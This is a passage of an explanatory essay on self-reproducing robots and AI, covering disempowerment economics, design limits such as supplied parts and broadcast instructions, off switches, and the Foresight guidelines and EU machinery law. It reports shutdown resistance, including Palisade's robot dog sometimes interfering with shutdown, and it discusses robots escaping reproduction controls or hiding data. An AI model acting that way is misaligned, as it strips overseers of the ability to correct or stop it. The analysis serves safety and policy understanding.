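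Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials and drive up the price of necessities.

Machines could certainly outbid people for electricity. Suppose a robot earns its owner $10 an hour after every cost except power, and uses half a kilowatt-hour in that time. The owner could pay up to

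$10 / 0.5 kilowatt-hours = $20 per kilowatt-hour

before the robot stopped being worth running. That is more than 100 times what American households paid in 2025. An AI chip that used a kilowatt and rented for $2 an hour could still bear a price of $2, over ten times the household rate.

The price would approach these limits only if supply could not grow. If companies could build more solar farms and batteries that supplied electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, competition among them would eventually bring the price back towards 10 cents, however much the robots earned. People would suffer most while demand grew faster than supply. Land is different because its supply can hardly grow.

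Data centres are an early, mild example of machines competing with people for energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. A billion robots would use roughly ten times the 2024 figure. Data centres cluster in a few places, however, and can raise prices there substantially. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern American states, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. In its auction for 2025–26, the price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total cost, to existing and expected data centres. Households and other businesses pay much of that through their bills.

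More demand for electricity does not always raise its price. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. New demand is cheap to serve only where there is spare capacity. Companies, not the AI in the data centres, bid for power, mostly to serve people who use their products, so the competition is still largely between one group of people and another.

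Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make disempowerment worse, but Jedlička finds none in their account that slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes long before the technology can do what they fear. Electricity is a good example because higher bills are easy to notice, and residents have already blocked or delayed data centres in several American states.

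Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they expect those who resist automation to lose to those who adopt it. Jedlička's objection is strong for the next few years, while voters, workers and customers still have considerable power. It weakens the longer people wait, because strikes and boycotts have little effect on an economy that no longer needs workers or customers.

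### What trade and property can protect

Many economists would reply that people can benefit from trading with machines that are better at everything. David Ricardo set out this principle, called comparative advantage, in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a machine can grow 10 kilograms of vegetables or make 10 circuit boards, while a person can grow 2 kilograms or make a tenth of a board. For every kilogram the machine grows, it makes one fewer board. Its owner therefore gains by buying vegetables from the person at half a board per kilogram. The person earns one board for an hour's gardening, ten times what they could have made in that hour.

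Both sides gain from trade as long as machines are scarce. If the owner can cheaply build a second machine to grow vegetables, the person has to match its price. If that machine gardened for $1 an hour, including its own cost and power, the person's wage for the same work would fall to about $1. Comparative advantage guarantees that the person can find something worth trading, but not that the trade will pay for food and rent. Horses are the usual example of this risk. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull carts, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling.

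Unlike horses, people can own land, power stations and factories, and if the machine economy needs these, their owners will collect rent and dividends from it. People could then grow richer even as their share of the economy shrank. If the economy became 100 times larger and people's share of it fell from 100 to 5 per cent, they would have five times as much as before. Many people might accept this relative disempowerment.

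The protection holds only if people keep their property. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machines would have reason to respect property law, because they would need it to trade and settle disputes with one another, and robbing people would put those arrangements at risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but a legal system that protects its members well can still protect outsiders badly. American settlers enforced contracts among themselves while their government broke many treaties with Native peoples and took their land.

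Ownership would also have to be widespread, because a person who owns no land or shares gains nothing directly when their value rises. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that millions died in the Bengal famine of 1943 mainly because food had become too expensive for rural labourers, not because the total supply had collapsed. Historians still dispute how large the shortage was, but Kulveit and colleagues fear the same mechanism, in which food prices can rise beyond what the poor can afford even if nobody else wants their food.

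Markets also protect only what somebody owns or the law puts a price on. A factory that buys its land and electricity fairly can still drain a shared aquifer or pollute the air. Governments can charge for such damage and tax machine profits to support people who own nothing. They have done both before, usually under pressure from people whose votes, labor and taxes they needed. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from automated companies would have less to fear from its citizens, and the people most dependent on its payments would have the least bargaining power.

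## What design limits and rules could keep such machines in check?

Governments may find automated companies hard to regulate once those companies pay most of the taxes. Engineers can act earlier by designing machines that cannot reproduce without something people control, such as a part, a fuel or a stream of instructions. Most of these proposals come from work on molecular machines, but they apply to robots too.

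### Parts and fuels that only people supply

Existing robots cannot make their own parts, which limits their ability to reproduce. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* explains that Amira Abdel-Rahman's assemblers at MIT need premade parts and can't build robots out of whatever they find. In the article, Hod Lipson says this rules out runaway replication, although later robots might make parts from materials that other robots collect.

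Xenobots depend on people in a similar way, since every generation needs fresh frog cells. In *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021), Sam Kriegman, the study's lead author, says it is very hard to keep them reproducing.

Freitas and Merkle would make this dependence deliberate. In their "vitamin architecture", a machine needs some substance or component that it cannot find in nature. If people stop delivering processors, no new robots appear, but the existing ones keep working and may salvage processors from broken ones. Cutting off a special fuel would stop the existing robots too, each as soon as its tank is empty.

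This kind of limit has worked well in biology. In 2015, two American teams reported engineering bacteria to need an amino acid that does not occur in nature. One team searched about 100 billion cells and found none that could grow without it.

A good vitamin for a robot is harder to find. Motors, batteries and ordinary chips are sold everywhere, so if one supplier refuses a builder, the builder can go to another. A special processor that the robot's other parts check for would be harder to replace, but people could still steal or stockpile it. Requiring a special fuel would also mean that owners could no longer charge the robot from a wall socket, which few would accept.

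### Instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carried a description of itself, but a machine can reproduce without one. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry out each step as it arrives and store nothing. They first build more constructors, then build something else when the instructions change. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make proteins but contain no plans of their own.

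If constructors receive their building instructions by broadcast, one that loses the signal cannot reproduce, and people can stop the whole population by switching off the transmitter. Because these constructors carry no description of themselves, they can't pass on a mutated one. The design also has a commercial advantage, since constructors without plans or computers are smaller and simpler.

The protection works only as long as the constructors cannot store the broadcast. The broadcast contains everything needed to build a constructor, so a machine that recorded one full cycle would have a description of itself, and most robots already have enough memory to do this. An attacker could also send the constructors different instructions. Encryption would make that harder, but anyone who captured the central computer would control every machine.

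### Copies that cannot vary

If machines do carry their own descriptions, engineers can try to make every copy exact. The description of NASA's lunar factory was about 272 billion bits long. If a copying device got one bit in a trillion wrong, nearly a quarter of the copies would contain at least one error. A machine could detect these errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description. It would recalculate the number from each new copy and discard the copy if the numbers didn't match. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random error would go undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

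The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, recommends encrypting a self-reproducing machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A machine with a scrambled blueprint could not build anything. Without encryption, a copying error might lead to a slightly different machine that reproduces faster.

Exact copying stops a lineage from evolving, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which reports that selection made language models better at replicating. But the paper also considers models that modify themselves and pass on the changes. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolvable AI to do something similar, improving its function by design without waiting for lucky mutations.

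A checksum gives no protection against deliberate changes, because whoever edits the description can calculate a new one. A digital signature is better because only someone with a secret key can produce it, but any machine can check it. Robots could then check that a design was approved without being able to approve one themselves. This would still fail if the key leaked or a robot's checking circuit stopped working.

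### A single place to reproduce

Ágoston Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, wants robots to vary, because variation lets them adapt to places their designers don't understand. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), he and three colleagues from ecology, law and philosophy consider how people could stay in control of such robots, which could do serious harm without human-level intelligence. They worry that a growing population could strip an area of resources. Robots might also evolve harmful ways of doing their jobs, such as dismantling houses for the stone, or become so capable that people hand control to them.

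Their main proposal is to allow reproduction only in a central facility. Its staff could then count every new robot, inspect its design before building it, test it before release and limit how many they made each day. If something went wrong, they could shut the facility.

A daily limit works best when robots also have a fixed lifespan. The population can then never exceed

births per day × lifespan in days

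With at most 10 births a day and a lifespan of 1,000 days, the population can't exceed 10,000 robots. Limiting each robot to two copies would be much less effective, because the population could still double every generation. A designer would also have to limit the number of generations. If the original robot and each descendant made two copies, and the tenth generation made none, there would be 2,047 robots in all.

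Robots that carry their own counters or expiry dates can escape these limits by accident. If one robot's counter sticks, its descendants can go on reproducing after the others have stopped, so selection favours this fault. The caps on human chromosomes set a comparable limit by shortening as cells divide, and most cancers get around it by rebuilding the caps. This is a good reason to keep the count in the facility rather than in the robots.

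Tests before release would miss rare faults. If a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 trials, a test of 300 trials has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. Müller and colleagues expect the same problem with evolving AI, because the tests will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that they examine what a system does and not how it works.

Eiben and colleagues discuss how evolving robots might get around their controls. They consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the designated place, but suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient they need to reproduce, in case they did. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing data about what they do, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Values built into the first robots could disappear in later generations, so staff would have to check for them in every new robot. Robots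 might also evolve big eyes or appealing sounds if people gave robots with these traits extra energy or let them reproduce.

For AI software, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over reproduction that is "absolute and complete". That would be hard to achieve, because copying a program doesn't require a factory. The closest equivalent is the supply of computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will at first decide which systems receive it, and therefore which lineages grow. In its model, though, the programs determine what their successors are like, so people could choose among the available designs but have little influence over what those designs are.

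Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the difference between controlled and uncontrolled reproduction until someone defines it in measurable terms. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it. Robot factories would need something similar, because automation can replace their workers one job at a time, with no obvious point at which reproduction begins.

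### An off switch that outranks the battery

A survival constraint takes precedence over a robot's task, so an off switch has to override that constraint. The simplest design has the switch cut power to the motors regardless of what the program calculates. A robot with just enough charge to reach its charger must then stop where it is, even if its battery then runs down. Some machines, such as drones, need a gentler procedure because they have to land first.

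Learning makes this harder. The small Khepera robot evolved to recharge because an empty battery ended its turn, so it scored fewer points. If being switched off also lowered a robot's score, selection would favour robots that avoided the switch. A designer could compensate the robot by crediting it with the points it would have earned. A robot that expected 60 more points would get 60 when someone switched it off, so it would gain nothing by resisting. But it would also gain nothing by keeping the switch working, and if the designer credited it with 70 by mistake, it would score more by getting itself switched off.

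Instructions alone are unreliable, since Palisade's robot dog sometimes interfered with a shutdown even when told to allow it. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher interviewed by Science News Explores, says nobody can give a robot guidelines for every situation it will meet. Both points favour an off switch that works regardless of what the robot has learned and is out of the robot's reach.

A shutdown mechanism works only if someone is willing to use it. Eiben and colleagues suggest that people might come to see evolved robots as a form of life and feel that shutting down their evolution was wrong. Owners who depend on a robot's work would also have a practical reason to hesitate.

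### The Foresight guidelines

The most detailed rules for self-reproducing machines are voluntary and apply to molecular machines. They came out of a workshop that the Foresight Institute and a partner organisation held in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the institute published them for open review the following year. Under these guidelines, replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment, they should copy information without errors, and every replicating system should leave a traceable record. The guidelines also recommend making replicators depend on supplied ingredients ("vitamins") and broadcast instructions, and giving them built-in expiry dates. They discourage evolution, which Eiben's robots would depend on.

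The institute modelled its guidelines on the American rules for recombinant DNA research. Privately funded laboratories followed those rules voluntarily, and the government relaxed them as experience grew. To encourage similar voluntary compliance, the guidelines suggest cheaper insurance for companies that follow them. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to write the guidelines, report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first business to support them and that the physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious".

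Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) turned the guidelines into scorecards that researchers, companies and governments could use to rate themselves from 0 to 5. Jacobstein admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He suggests developing defences that would work like an immune system, though these could be turned against their owners.

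The guidelines' supporters disagree about bans. Freitas and Merkle want national and international law to prohibit any replicator that could evolve or compete with living things for resources. Jacobstein replies, in effect, that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. He adds that controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because their materials are scarce, whereas molecular machines could be made of carbon, which is abundant. His argument is weaker for robots because they need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore enforce a ban on self-reproducing robots more easily than one on molecular machines.

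### What the law requires

Machinery law deals mainly with the safety of individual machines. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation covers most robots sold there. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of higher-risk product that an independent body must assess before sale. One is safety components that use machine learning and can change their behaviour, such as a learning system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. Another is machines with such systems built in. A robot would not need outside assessment just because it learned a faster way to fold laundry.

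The Regulation's general safety requirements also oblige manufacturers to consider the hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves in the ways they intend. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Most machines also need an emergency stop. Energy-seeking robots must also not endanger people on their way to a charging station.

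These rules apply from 20 January 2027. Machines sold before then must comply with a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In July 2026 the EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery law will now cover AI in machines, because lawmakers wanted to avoid overlapping requirements. The detailed duties for high-risk AI have yet to be set by a further legal act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that agreed technical standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, although the general safety requirements apply in full.

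None of this restricts reproduction. If one robot built another, the person or company that sold the second robot or put it into service would be its legal manufacturer. This rule partly answers the question Eiben and colleagues raise about who would be responsible for a robot several generations removed from any human designer. The rule doesn't help if nobody sells or operates the offspring. The Regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, which is where robots have copied themselves so far.

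No law in force appears to regulate physical self-reproduction as such. The closest is a 2003 provision in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, which requires only a one-time study of whether standards or guidelines are needed for "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature. It places no duty on anyone who builds such a machine. The Foresight guidelines helped shape the wording of the original bill.

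### What the limits cost

Self-reproducing robots would be most useful far from suppliers and operators, where these limits are most inconvenient. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* proposes keeping the designs for space robots on Earth and broadcasting them. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. If building a robot took 10,000 steps and each had to wait for a reply, the delays would total about seven hours. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, a reply takes about 40 minutes, and the delays would total nine months. Engineers could send longer blocks of instructions, but the robots would then have to store more of the design and correct more of their own mistakes.

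Making the machines depend on supplied parts is a smaller sacrifice. Chips are light, and the plans for asteroid robots and for NASA's lunar factory already allowed for bringing the hardest parts from Earth. For now, the economical design also lets people stop the machines by withholding parts. That would change if a small machine could make good chips from local rock, because its owners would save money by removing the limit.

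An earthquake that blocks roads and brings down radio masts would cut off a rescue robot's supply of special fuel and its broadcast instructions. The robot would need to find its own power, but it would not need to reproduce, so a ban on copying would not hinder it. Such limits are hardest to reconcile with the mission of a probe sent to another star. Even at the nearest one, the probe would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth, and no spare parts would arrive in time. To reproduce there, it would have to carry its own description and make its own chips.
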